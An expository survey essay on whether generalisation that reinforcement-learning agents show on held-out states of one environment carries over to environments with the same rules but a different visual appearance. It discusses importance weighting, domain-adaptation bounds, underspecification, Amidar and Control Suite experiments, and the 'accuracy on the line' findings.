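# Whether generalisation found within one environment holds in environments that look different

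## Environments, held-out states and changes of appearance

In machine learning, generalisation means performing well on cases that were absent from training. Researchers who train neural networks to act in video games, in simulated kitchens or on robots usually measure it inside a single environment, a world with fixed rules, rewards and appearance. They train a network on some situations in that environment, test it on others they held out, and report that it generalises if it does well on those.

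A result of this kind is a within-environment finding. It does not show what the network would do in a world that has the same rules but looks so different that its images had almost no chance of appearing in training. This matters in practice because engineers often train robots in simulation and then run them in real rooms. Most research on the question comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward.

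### One maze, two drawings

In a maze ten squares wide and ten deep, for example, a walker moves one square at a time and earns a reward for reaching the exit. The state is the actual positions of the walls, the walker and the exit. A function called the renderer turns the state into an observation, here an image, and the network receives only the observation.

The maze can be drawn by two renderers. The plain one draws black corridors, white walls, a red dot for the walker and a green square for the exit. The garden one draws the same maze as a park seen from above, with gravel paths, hedges, a person in a hat for the walker and an iron gate for the exit. If the exit is one square to the left of the walker, the correct move in both drawings is to go left. Changing the renderer while keeping the rules and rewards the same is called a visual shift.

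Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, a set of tests built on a simple running-and-jumping game, work out what follows from such a swap. Let R(o | s) be the probability that the renderer draws image o for state s, and N(a | o) the probability that the network answers image o with action a. The probability of action a in state s is then

P(a | s) = Σ N(a | o) × R(o | s), summed over all images o.

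They prove that if the network reacts only to the current image, it earns exactly the reward that a player would earn by following P directly on the states. A new renderer can therefore change the score only by changing which actions the network takes in the same states, not by making the task itself harder.

This reasoning holds only if the new image still contains the information the task requires. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the block Markov decision process, a model with that property, in which a few hidden states generate many observations and each observation comes from only one state. Both drawings of the maze have this property, but a garden whose trees hid the walker would not. Failure there would result from missing information, so it would not be evidence about generalisation.

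### How far a test lies from training

The easiest test puts the walker on an unfamiliar square of a familiar maze. A harder test uses a new maze from the same generator, the program that turns random numbers into levels. A familiar maze in the garden style is a harder test still, or at least a different kind of test. The unfamiliar square and the new maze both count as held-out states, and results on either are within-environment findings.

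In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) sort states by how an agent could reach them. On-policy states are those the trained agent reaches, with more than some tiny probability, when it plays as usual from the usual start. Off-policy states are those it could reach by playing differently. Unreachable states are valid states that no way of playing leads to. In their example, every move on a grid goes right, either straight or diagonally, so an agent that starts partway down the left side can never reach the top left corner, although it could get from there to the goal.

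Witty and colleagues have a good reason to emphasise unreachable states. An agent with only a lookup table could visit every reachable state during training and store the best move for each. It would score perfectly on-policy and off-policy, but few people would say that it generalises.

Walls do not move during play, so an agent cannot reach a new maze from the old ones. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small world of four connected rooms whose layout is also fixed during play. They trained agents on 40 starting situations and tested them on two sets, one that changed only the agent's position and direction and another that also changed the layout of the rooms. More exploration during training raised scores on both sets, so practice on reachable states can also improve performance on unreachable ones.

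This sorting does not concern appearance, since a state drawn as a garden is still the same state. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides the useful distinction for appearance. It uses "context" for whatever stays fixed during one attempt at a task, such as the layout, the colours or the camera angle, and distinguishes between test contexts that come from the same distribution as the training contexts and those that come from a different one. "Zero-shot" means that the network gets no further training in the test environment.

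Their standard example of the same distribution is Procgen, a collection of games with computer-generated levels. Researchers train an agent on 200 levels of a game and test it on the full range that the generator can produce. As Kirk and colleagues point out, a generator that determines everything from one random seed lets the experimenter choose only the number of training levels. The experimenter cannot use it to create a level outside its range. This is probably one reason within-environment findings are so common. Procgen levels also vary in both appearance and layout, so researchers cannot tell from a drop in score which of the two caused it.

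| Test | What is new | Could play in the training levels lead there? | Could the training generator produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New state | The walker's square | Yes | Yes |
| New level | The walls | No | Yes |
| New style | The drawing | To the state, but never to the image | No |

### Support and near-zero probability

The last column of the table depends on support, the set of observations that the training distribution can produce with non-negligible probability. This probability has to be judged for groups of images, because every single image is improbable. A generator with a million equally likely plain mazes draws each one, including any held-out maze, with probability one in a million. But it is certain to draw some plain maze, and has almost no chance of drawing any garden maze. Here, an image has near-zero probability when it belongs to a group of images that training had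 almost no chance of producing.

An image's probability density can be a very poor guide to whether it resembles typical samples. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) gives the example of images whose pixels are drawn independently from a bell curve centred on mid-grey. The all-grey image has the highest probability density, but samples almost never resemble it because nearly all the probability lies in a shell some distance away.

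D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, describe other difficulties in defining "out-of-distribution" (drawn from a different distribution than the training data). A little noise is enough to take a photograph outside the set of natural images, yet it seems odd to call a slightly speckled photograph out-of-distribution. A rule based on typical samples avoids some of these problems but has to judge sets of images rather than single images. They doubt that a single agreed definition is easy to find. This matters for a plain maze with slightly greyer walls, but hardly at all for the garden maze.

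### Measures of looking different

The simplest way to measure how different two images look is to subtract one from the other, pixel by pixel, and add up the differences. This measure doesn't depend on what the images show. D'Angelo and Henning trained models to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, and found that some images from outside the training distribution were closer to the training digits, by pixel distance, than some test digits were.

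Another approach is to train a separate classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, prove that with unlimited data its accuracy cannot exceed ½ Σ max(p(x), q(x)), where p and q are the probabilities of image x in the two environments. This limit is 50% when the distributions are identical and 100% when their supports do not overlap. Once the supports are separate, accuracy cannot show how different the environments look. A classifier could perfectly separate plain mazes from garden mazes, but also white walls from very slightly grey ones.

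Classifiers also pick up differences that people miss. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to identify which of three large collections of internet images each image came from. It was right on 84.7% of new images, against 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. When Liu and He made three artificial collections from a single source, the network did no better than chance on new images, so the differences it had found between the original collections were real.

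The remaining measure uses the trained network's internal responses. Many such networks have an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a policy, which chooses an action from those numbers. *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology* (2019), which studies microscope images of tissue, proposes comparing the internal responses that two sets of images produce, and calls the difference "representation shift". The shift is small when the images are alike. It is also small when the network maps different images to similar numbers, as a good maze player would with the two drawings.

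Internal distance carries information. Witty and colleagues found that agents playing the arcade game Amidar did worst in the states furthest, by this measure, from their training. But a small distance can also mean that the network fails to represent a difference that matters. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A standard distance measure on the internal features separated the dogs from the training classes with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. In the maze, each garden image would have to be close to the plain image of the same state, not just to plain images in general, and apart from states that require a different move. This is why some researchers treat the encoder as the deciding factor.

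Different measures of the same data can seem to conflict. *Dual-Stage Invariant Continual Learning under Extreme Visual Sparsity* (2026) compares the internal features of three image domains. Two statistical distances between the domains ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 and from 0.011 to 0.032, which the paper describes as fairly low, but a classifier told the domains apart with at least 97.3% accuracy. These results are compatible, because a shift can be small on average but consistent enough for a classifier to detect.

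How different two environments look to a person also doesn't predict very well how much an agent's performance will drop. In the tests by Cherepanov and colleagues, changing a black background to a purple one cut an agent's success rate by 92%. Replacing one photographic background with another cut it by about 10%, and agents trained on three photographs showed no drop on a new one.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

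Someone who cites a within-environment finding as evidence about the garden might mean that the score will stay the same. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) defines visual generalisation this way, requiring that the expected reward under the training and test renderers differ by less than some small amount. A report of this difference should also give the score itself because, as Kirk and colleagues note, an agent that acts at random will probably show no gap.

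A weaker claim is that the ranking of models will stay the same. Suppose network A solves 95% of held-out plain mazes and network B solves 90%, and in the garden they solve 60% and 50%. Both scores are much lower in the garden, but A still ranks above B, and the ranking may be all that matters to a researcher choosing between two training methods.

How training methods rank can also depend on how the test data differ from the training data. Ye and colleagues compared 16 training methods for image classifiers under two kinds of change. In one, the test images contained features absent from training. In the other, the features were familiar but their link to the right answer had changed. Most of the methods beat ordinary training under no more than one of the two. Both kinds of change were out-of-distribution, so the comparison does not show whether a ranking on held-out levels would hold in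 a new visual style.

The most ambitious claim is that the network has learned the task and not a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in training but has no necessary link to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. A network could sort them by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position, which happened to correlate with the type of object. All three rules pass a test drawn from the training distribution, so passing it does not show which rule the network learned. In this example, it had learned position. In the maze, the equivalent would be an exit that sits in the top right corner of every level the generator makes. A network that heads for that corner could do well on any number of held-out mazes from that generator.

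A test can expose a shortcut without introducing a new visual style. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on models pre-trained on images and text. In the training data it considers, each instruction tends to appear with a particular irrelevant visual cue, so a robot can succeed by following the cue and ignoring the instruction. The test puts familiar instructions and cues in new combinations, pairing the instruction for one task with the cue for another, and counts how often the robot attempts the cue's task.

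A network's score in a new environment does not always show whether it has learned the task. A network that simply heads for the top right corner would keep its score in the garden if the gate also stood there. A network that had learned to find routes through plain mazes might fail in the garden because its encoder did not represent hedges as walls.

There are three broad views on whether a finding from one environment holds in environments that look different. The first is that the finding is no guide to performance under a new appearance. The second is that it carries over, because whatever makes a network better on held-out states tends to make it better elsewhere too. The third is that it carries over only as far as the network represents the same state in similar ways under both appearances.

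## The case that findings stop at the training environment

Some researchers argue that a finding from one environment is no guide to how a network will perform in environments that look different. They point out that training and testing both use images from the training environment only. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, to reduce its average error on images from that environment. A held-out test estimates the same average using images that were left out of training.

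### The argument from missing training signal

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training and held-out tests both measure average error under the training distribution.
2. Images with near-zero probability under that distribution have almost no effect on the average.
3. Images from an environment that looks quite different have near-zero probability.
4. So neither training nor the test constrains what the network does with those images.

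The arithmetic is simple. Let q be the total probability that the maze generator produces a garden image during training. Then

average error = (1 − q) × error on plain images + q × error on garden images.

Suppose q, the probability of a garden image, is one in a billion. If two networks behave identically on plain mazes, but one is right on every garden image and the other is wrong on all of them, their average errors differ by one billionth.

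A held-out test would almost never detect this difference. Only about one in a thousand tests of a million images each would include a garden image, and a wrong answer on that image would raise the measured error by one in a million, for example from 5% to 5.0001%. If a network trains on 50 million images, there is about a 5% chance that its training data would include a garden image, and that image would be only one of the 50 million that influence its weights.

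In reinforcement learning, the network's choices affect which images it sees, but exploring plain mazes never leads to a garden image, so exploration does not raise q.

The same weights process both kinds of image, so training on plain mazes also changes how the network responds to garden mazes. Training never corrects those responses, but they could still be good, so the argument does not show that the network will fail on garden mazes. Critics also reply that held-out states are new to the network, so success on them is already a form of extrapolation.

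### Reweighting the training images

Statisticians have a standard method for predicting error in one environment from data gathered in another. Importance weighting counts a training image more heavily if it is more common in the new environment, and less heavily if it is rarer. The weight of image x is

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_train(x).

For example, suppose 90% of training images show small mazes, where a network errs 2% of the time, and 10% show large mazes, where it errs 20% of the time. Its average error is 3.8%. If half the images in the new environment show large mazes, each small-maze training image gets a weight of about 0.56 and each large-maze image a weight of 5. The weighted average error is 11%, the correct figure for the new environment.

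This doesn't work for the garden. All the training images are plain, and plain images never occur in the garden, so every training image has a weight of zero. The weighted error is therefore zero for any network. Computing the weight of a garden image would require dividing by zero.

If garden images have a one-in-a-billion probability in training, the weights are defined but no more useful. If the new environment contains only garden images, each of them gets a weight of about a billion. For a network that gets them all wrong, about 999 out of every 1,000 tests with a million images would give an estimated error of zero, and the other would typically give 100,000%. These estimates average out to the correct 100%, but no single test comes close to it.

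According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019), the missing condition is that every input that can occur in the new environment must have at least some minimum probability density in training. As that minimum shrinks, the weighted estimates become more erratic, and without a minimum the method does not apply without modification.

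Partial overlap causes problems too. In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove that when a new environment shares some inputs with training and adds others, the weighted error is always lower than the true error, because it leaves out the error on the added inputs.

Fang and colleagues illustrate this with points in a grid of four squares. Training covers the two squares on the left, and the test covers all four. Importance weighting fails completely in one version of the task but works well in another, even though it ignores half the squares, so a classifier can be good even when the estimate is too low. They propose adding labelled examples from the missing squares to the training data, which is sensible but isn't possible in zero-shot transfer.

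### A bound on error in the new environment

If the error in a new environment cannot be estimated directly, it might still be possible to find an upper limit on it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove such a limit for tasks with two possible answers, such as turning left or right at a junction. Let H be the set of functions from images to answers that training could produce. For every function h in H,

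error_new(h) ≤ error_train(h) + ½d + λ.

The terms on the right have the following meanings:

- **error_train(h)** is how often h gives the wrong answer in the training environment.
- **d** is a measure of the distance between the two environments. For any two functions in H, compare how often they disagree on training images with how often they disagree on new ones. The largest gap that any pair produces is ½d, which lies between 0 and 1.
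- **λ** is the lowest combined error, adding both environments together, that any single function in H achieves. If no function does well in both, λ is large and training in one environment is a poor way to prepare for the other.

To prove the bound, let h* be the function that achieves λ. In the new environment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often there than on training images, where they disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

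If the training error were 5%, ½d were 10% and λ were 2%, the error in the new environment would be at most 17%, which would be a useful guarantee.

But suppose H contains two functions that disagree on 0% of training images and 100% of new ones. Then ½d is 1 and the bound is at least 100%. Every function meets that limit, so the bound rules nothing out. A flexible network can easily represent such a pair. For example, one function could turn the correct way in both drawings of the maze, while the other turns the correct way in plain mazes but the wrong way whenever the image contains hedges.

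Johansson and colleagues give a very small example. Points lie in a square, and the correct label depends only on whether a point is in the upper half. The training points come from the upper left and lower right quarters, and the new points come from the other two. The rules "upper half" and "left half" both fit the training points perfectly, but on the new points the first is always right and the second is always wrong. The bound is 100% for both rules, and nothing in the training data or the unlabelled new points favours one over the other.

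A vacuous bound therefore gives no guarantee, but it does not predict failure. The bound can also be vacuous for changes that few people would worry about. If H includes functions that reverse their answers when the walls are very slightly greyer, ½d is 1 for that change too.

For large networks the bound has a further weakness. Researchers have to estimate d from a sample of m images from each environment, which adds a term to the bound:

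4 × √((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m).

Here v is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible the set of functions is, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. If v were one million, bringing this term below 0.1 would take more than 80 billion images from each environment. With fewer images, the bound could be uninformative even if the two environments were identical.

Johansson and colleagues conclude that successful transfer often depends entirely on the right assumptions about things nobody can observe. For neural networks, the assumptions that matter are about which function training tends to produce, out of the many that fit the training data equally well.

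### Equal scores, different networks

Researchers can test whether a network's held-out score determines its performance in other environments by training the same network many times. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks with about the same held-out score. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the initial weights. If changing the seed changes performance in other environments but not the held-out score, then the held-out score does not determine that performance.

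D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Among these copies, accuracy on the original photographs did not reliably predict accuracy on the altered ones.

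Pairs of the networks also gave different answers more often on unfamiliar images. They differed 51% of the time on average on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions, compared with about 25% on held-out ImageNet photographs of the same types of object.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar result with medical images. They trained ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. Accuracy varied more between the networks on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set.

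In underspecification, a good rule fits the data as well as a bad one, and which one training produces depends on chance. This differs from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. If surgeons tend to draw ink marks around cancerous moles, for example, a network can improve its held-out score by looking for ink. Any network that does well on such data should then fail in much the same way where there are no marks.

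These results support only part of the argument from missing training signal. The 50 networks differed more on pixelated photographs, but the spread was small compared with the 56-point drop they shared. If training had placed no limits on their responses, the networks could have varied much more.

The networks' original scores were also nearly identical, so the weak correlation does not show whether a network with a much better held-out score would also do better on altered images. D'Amour and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models with more training data improved on both.

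### The Amidar experiment

Witty and colleagues tested in detail whether a high score means that a reinforcement learning agent has learned the game. They used Amidar, in which the player moves around a grid of 88 line segments and earns points for each segment it crosses for the first time. Five enemies patrol the grid, and the game ends if one of them touches the player. They built their own version of Amidar so that they could edit its state directly.

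The agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each possible action and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. It received the four most recent screens in greyscale and trained for about 50 million actions. Every game began from the same position, and the enemies followed a fixed timetable.

The researchers then made five kinds of change to the starting position. In one example, they filled in a single segment before play began. This left the level slightly closer to completion, but the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude. The agent did worst when some segments were already filled and when the player started in a random place. In these games it mostly stood still and often lost without crossing a single segment.

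A drop in reward could also mean that the modified game is harder. To check this, Witty and colleagues trained a separate benchmark agent on each modified game. They compared its reward with what the original agent earned in the original game:

| Change to the starting position | Benchmark agent's reward, compared with the original |
|---|---|
| One vertical segment added | 94% |
| Player placed at random, away from enemies | 90% |
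| One to four segments already filled | 77% |
| One enemy moved 1–20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

Four of the five games remained learnable, so their difficulty cannot explain a collapse in the original agent's score. The exception is Amidar with fewer enemies, which should be easier than the original game, so the benchmark agent's training probably went wrong. Whatever the reason, the original agent's results in that game are weaker evidence of a failure to generalise.

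The network's estimates of future reward also became less accurate in unfamiliar positions, where they were always too high. In normal play the errors were small, and the estimates were too high about as often as too low. The overestimates were larger in the edited positions than in positions that human players, other agents or a few random moves had reached in the ordinary game.

Witty and colleagues also tried several changes to training. Shorter training and smaller networks helped a little, but starting each training game with 50 random actions helped most. It nearly doubled the agent's reward both when the agent took over from human players and in all five modified games. When one enemy had moved, the agent's reward came close to that of the benchmark agent, which had trained on that change.

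This study shows that an agent can score well in normal play and still fail after a small change. It provides much less evidence about new appearances, because the researchers changed the game's layout but not its drawing style. A filled segment looks the same whether the player or the experimenter filled it. The equivalent for the maze network would be failing on new plain mazes.

An agent that can't cope with one filled segment may still cope with a world that looks completely different, and the reverse is also possible, because the two changes require different abilities. Filling a segment changes which route is best, so the agent has to plan again. Redrawing the maze as a garden doesn't change the best move in any state, so the agent only has to recognise the state.

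The fixed start also limits what we can conclude from the experiment. An agent that meets the same opening and the same enemy movements in every game can do well by learning one good route. A network trained on hundreds of different levels cannot rely on a single route so easily. The large gain from random opening moves suggests that narrow training caused much of the failure, and the agent had never passed a test on held-out levels. The Amidar results are therefore a good reason to distrust a high score in normal play, but they don't show that generalisation found within one environment failed to carry over to another.

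### Experiments that changed only the appearance

Other early experiments came closer to changing only how the environment looked. Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained an agent on Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They then tested it on four versions with the same rules but an altered picture, adding a brick-sized rectangle, a square that moved between three positions, green lines across the background, or diagonal lines on the left. The agent scored 302 in the original game and between 0 and 3 in the altered ones.

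When trained further in the altered games, the agent took at best as long to learn as a network trained from scratch. In the game with the extra rectangle, new networks reliably passed 300 points, while the previously trained ones struggled to pass 200 in the same amount of training.

Gamrian and Goldberg then left the agent unchanged and trained a second network to translate images of each altered game back into the original style. With the translated images, the agent scored between 300 and 362, so it could evidently still play Breakout and had failed because the images looked different. However, Gamrian and Goldberg chose among versions of the translator by checking how well the agent scored with each, so the altered games provided some feedback before the final test.

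They also trained an agent on the first level of the driving game Road Fighter, and it scored zero on every later level. This result is harder to interpret because the later levels differ in features such as road width as well as in appearance.

The next experiments used the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physical tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk or catching a ball in a cup. In *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, Grigsby and Qi (2020) trained agents on six of these tasks in their standard appearance, then tested each agent in 100 other appearances, with different floors, backgrounds, body colours, lighting and camera positions. They used three training methods, and scores fell by 74% to 100% for every combination of method and task. The best walking agent's score fell from 919 to 28.

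Grigsby and Qi also changed one feature at a time. The table shows the scores of two agents on the ball-catching task. One trained on randomly cropped images, and the other on cropped images that had also passed through random filters, which change colours and textures.

| What changed | Cropping only | Cropping and random filters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 935 | 949 |
| Lighting | 919 | 948 |
| Camera | 873 | 865 |
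| Body colour | 261 | 938 |
| Floor | 147 | 933 |
| Background | 119 | 582 |
| Everything | 103 | 411 |

The random filters made changes of floor almost harmless, although the agent had never seen the rock, grass and sand textures in the test. When Grigsby and Qi drew a single state with hundreds of different floors, this agent's encoder also gave more consistent outputs than that of the agent trained on cropping alone. The filters were much less effective on the hopping task, where the score still fell from 848 to 2 when everything changed. (On that task, Grigsby and Qi used a simpler filter that only shuffled colours.)

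Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, measured how large a change agents could tolerate. They trained agents on the standard images, then gradually altered the colours, the camera position or the background. The best agents lost half their score at these points:

- **Colours:** when each colour channel could shift by up to 60% of its range.
- **Camera:** when the camera could turn by up to 18 degrees in each direction and sit between 0.9 and 1.3 times its usual distance away.
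- **Background:** when a video made up less than 10% of a blend with the original background.

A faint video that would hardly bother a person therefore did as much damage as a dramatic change of colours.

Stone and colleagues also found that methods with similar scores on the standard images could perform differently when the images changed. Their four best methods averaged between 801 and 836 points in the original environment. When the colours changed, the methods that used the SAC learning algorithm held up better than those that used QT-Opt. But when all three distractions were present in both training and testing, the QT-Opt methods did best. The original scores would have given a researcher little idea which methods would do better under either condition.

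These experiments are the most direct early support for the view that findings don't hold outside the training environment. But the agents were small networks that learned from scratch, and their environment looked the same throughout training. In the Control Suite, generalisation within the training environment was tested only on new starting positions, so the finding that failed to carry over was modest. Later researchers ran similar tests on newer agents, using modified Atari games and simulated robots.

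The size of the losses is also hard to explain by missing training signal alone. The standard Control Suite has fixed lighting and a fixed background, so the agents could not have seen any others in training. By the missing-signal argument, their responses to new lighting and new backgrounds were therefore equally unconstrained. Yet the ball-catching agent trained on cropped images kept 98% of its score under new lighting and only 13% against new backgrounds. In a running task, new lighting cut the score of the same type of agent by 55%.

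## The case that findings carry over to new appearances

The ball-catching agent coped with new lighting but not with new backgrounds, and part of the reason must be how networks generalise. A network's design and training method give it built-in tendencies that affect how it responds to any new image.

Researchers who expect findings to carry over point out that "any new image" includes the held-out images that networks do well on. They can also cite a large set of experiments in which the models that did best on held-out images also did best on images from elsewhere.

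### Held-out images already require extrapolation

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, base their argument on the convex hull of the training images. This is the set of all images that someone could make by blending training images together:

x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N,

where no weight w is negative and the weights add up to 1. Predicting the answer for an image inside the hull counts as interpolation, and for an image outside it as extrapolation.

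New images easily fall outside the hull. Suppose there were 1,000 training images and every pixel value varied independently. A given pixel value in a new image would fall outside the range seen in training about 0.2% of the time. But a colour photograph of just 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the chance that all of them would fall within range is only about 0.2%. Even an image with every value in range could lie outside the hull.

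Real pixels are not independent, so Balestriero and colleagues also measured real images. In three standard collections, the share of test images inside the hull fell towards zero as they included more pixels, long before they reached the full image. The same happened with the internal features of a network trained on ImageNet. With 10 of its 512 features, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images, compared with 26% for 20 features and 1% for 30.

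They conclude that today's networks are almost always extrapolating, and that extrapolation is therefore not a sign of poor performance. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already made a similar point about data with many independent dimensions.

This is a good reply to the claim that networks work only within the region their training images span, but a weaker reply to the argument from missing training signal, which is about probability rather than geometry. A held-out plain maze lies outside the hull of the training images but inside the support of the training distribution, because the generator regularly draws mazes like it, and a held-out test measures how the network handles them. A garden maze lies outside both. An equal blend of two plain mazes lies inside the hull but outside the support, because the generator would never draw it.

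An image's novelty alone is therefore not a reason to expect failure, because tendencies can work well on plain mazes that are also new. Those tendencies could still work badly on gardens, so the reply does not show that transfer happens.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, also disputes the claim that networks extrapolate at all. A maze can illustrate the disagreement. If a network has seen the walker at both ends of a corridor, a walker in the middle is at an in-between position, but the image is not a blend of the other two, which would show two faint walkers. The middle image therefore counts as interpolation in terms of the walker's position but not in terms of pixels.

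Bonnasse-Gahot looked for such underlying positions in networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs. He trained a second network to compress the 128 values in the last hidden layer into a few numbers and reconstruct the original values from them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the original accuracy. In this compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

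However, compression can mislead. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight common dimension-reduction methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube, where every corner lies outside the convex hull of the others. In the resulting two-dimensional pictures, many corners appeared to lie between others. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check makes his result more credible than a picture alone would, but it does not fully rule out a similar distortion.

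His more useful finding is that a test image's closeness to the training images in the network's internal space predicted accuracy better than the hull did. The network was more likely to classify closer images correctly, and this pattern was stronger in better networks. This matches what Witty and colleagues found in Amidar, and suggests that success in the garden would depend on where the encoder places garden images.

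### Accuracy on the line

The main evidence that findings carry over comes from image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on held-out images and on images from a different distribution. The models included many kinds of neural network as well as older methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training images. Miller and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on the held-out images against its accuracy on the different distribution.

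In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for, so a value of 1 means every point is on the line. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

| Training and held-out images | New images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A re-creation of CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
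| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | A re-creation of ImageNet | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered household objects | The same objects on other textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained models | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
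| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line. For example, networks trained on a small random part of CIFAR-10 were less accurate on both sets of images, by the amounts the line predicted.

The experiment with household objects is the closest to a visual shift. Networks estimated an object's position and orientation from one image. Miller and colleagues rendered the objects on surfaces with 60 different textures, which they divided into two groups with different material properties. They trained on one group and tested on the other, keeping the objects, the lighting and the range of poses the same. The networks that did best on familiar textures also did best on new ones. But the training images already showed many textures, which gave the networks some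 incentive to ignore the surface, and training an agent on a single style of maze provides no such incentive.

### From a held-out score to a new score

The lines are straight only after the accuracies are rescaled. Miller and colleagues used the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches out the extremes, so the distance from 98% to 99% is roughly ten times the distance from 50% to 51%.

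Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, give the fitted line for CIFAR-10 and its re-creation:

probit(new accuracy) = 0.768 × probit(held-out accuracy) − 0.287.

A network with 95% held-out accuracy has a probit value of 1.645. Multiplying by 0.768 and subtracting 0.287 gives 0.976, which corresponds to 83.6% accuracy.

| Held-out accuracy | Probit value | Value on the line | Predicted new accuracy |
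|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.70 | 75.7% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.98 | 83.6% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.50 | 93.3% |

The ranking is the same on both sets of images, but the scores are much lower on the new ones. The network that scored 95% on the original images makes more than three times as many errors on the new ones, even though the people who built the new set tried to copy the original procedure. The almost perfect correlation is therefore evidence that rankings carry over, even though the scores themselves do not.

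A loss of this size could be disastrous for an agent. Suppose a game lasts 50 moves, any wrong move ends the attempt, and the same line applies to single moves. An agent that chose correctly 99% of the time in the training environment would finish 61% of its attempts there and about 3% in the new one. An agent that chose correctly 99.5% of the time would go from 78% to about 10%. Most people would say that both agents had failed to generalise, even though the line held perfectly for single moves. In many games an agent can recover from mistakes, so the drop would often be smaller, but regular behaviour in classifiers is compatible with the collapses that Grigsby and Qi found in agents.

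R² can also be high across all models but much lower among models with nearly equal scores. If models typically differ by 20 percentage points along the line and stray from it by 1 point, R² is 20² / (20² + 1²), or 0.998. If they differ by only 1 point along the line and stray from it by the same amount as before, R² is 0.5. The results of Miller and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues, whose 50 networks had almost identical held-out scores. The line can separate a weak model from a strong one, but it is little help in comparing two methods half a point apart.

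### Why the scores might line up

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, offer a simple explanation. Suppose each model has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images in a test set follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If a model's chance of being right depends on its skill minus the image's difficulty, converted to a probability with the bell curve, then

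probit(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(1 + σ²).

This is a linear function of skill. A second test set has a different μ and σ, but its function is also linear, so the two accuracies fall on a straight line when plotted against each other. Harder images lower every score without changing the order.

The explanation assumes that one skill determines performance on both sets of images. That is plausible for two collections of photographs made in the same way, but people disagree about whether it holds for plain mazes and garden mazes, because planning a route and recognising a hedge as a wall could be separate skills.

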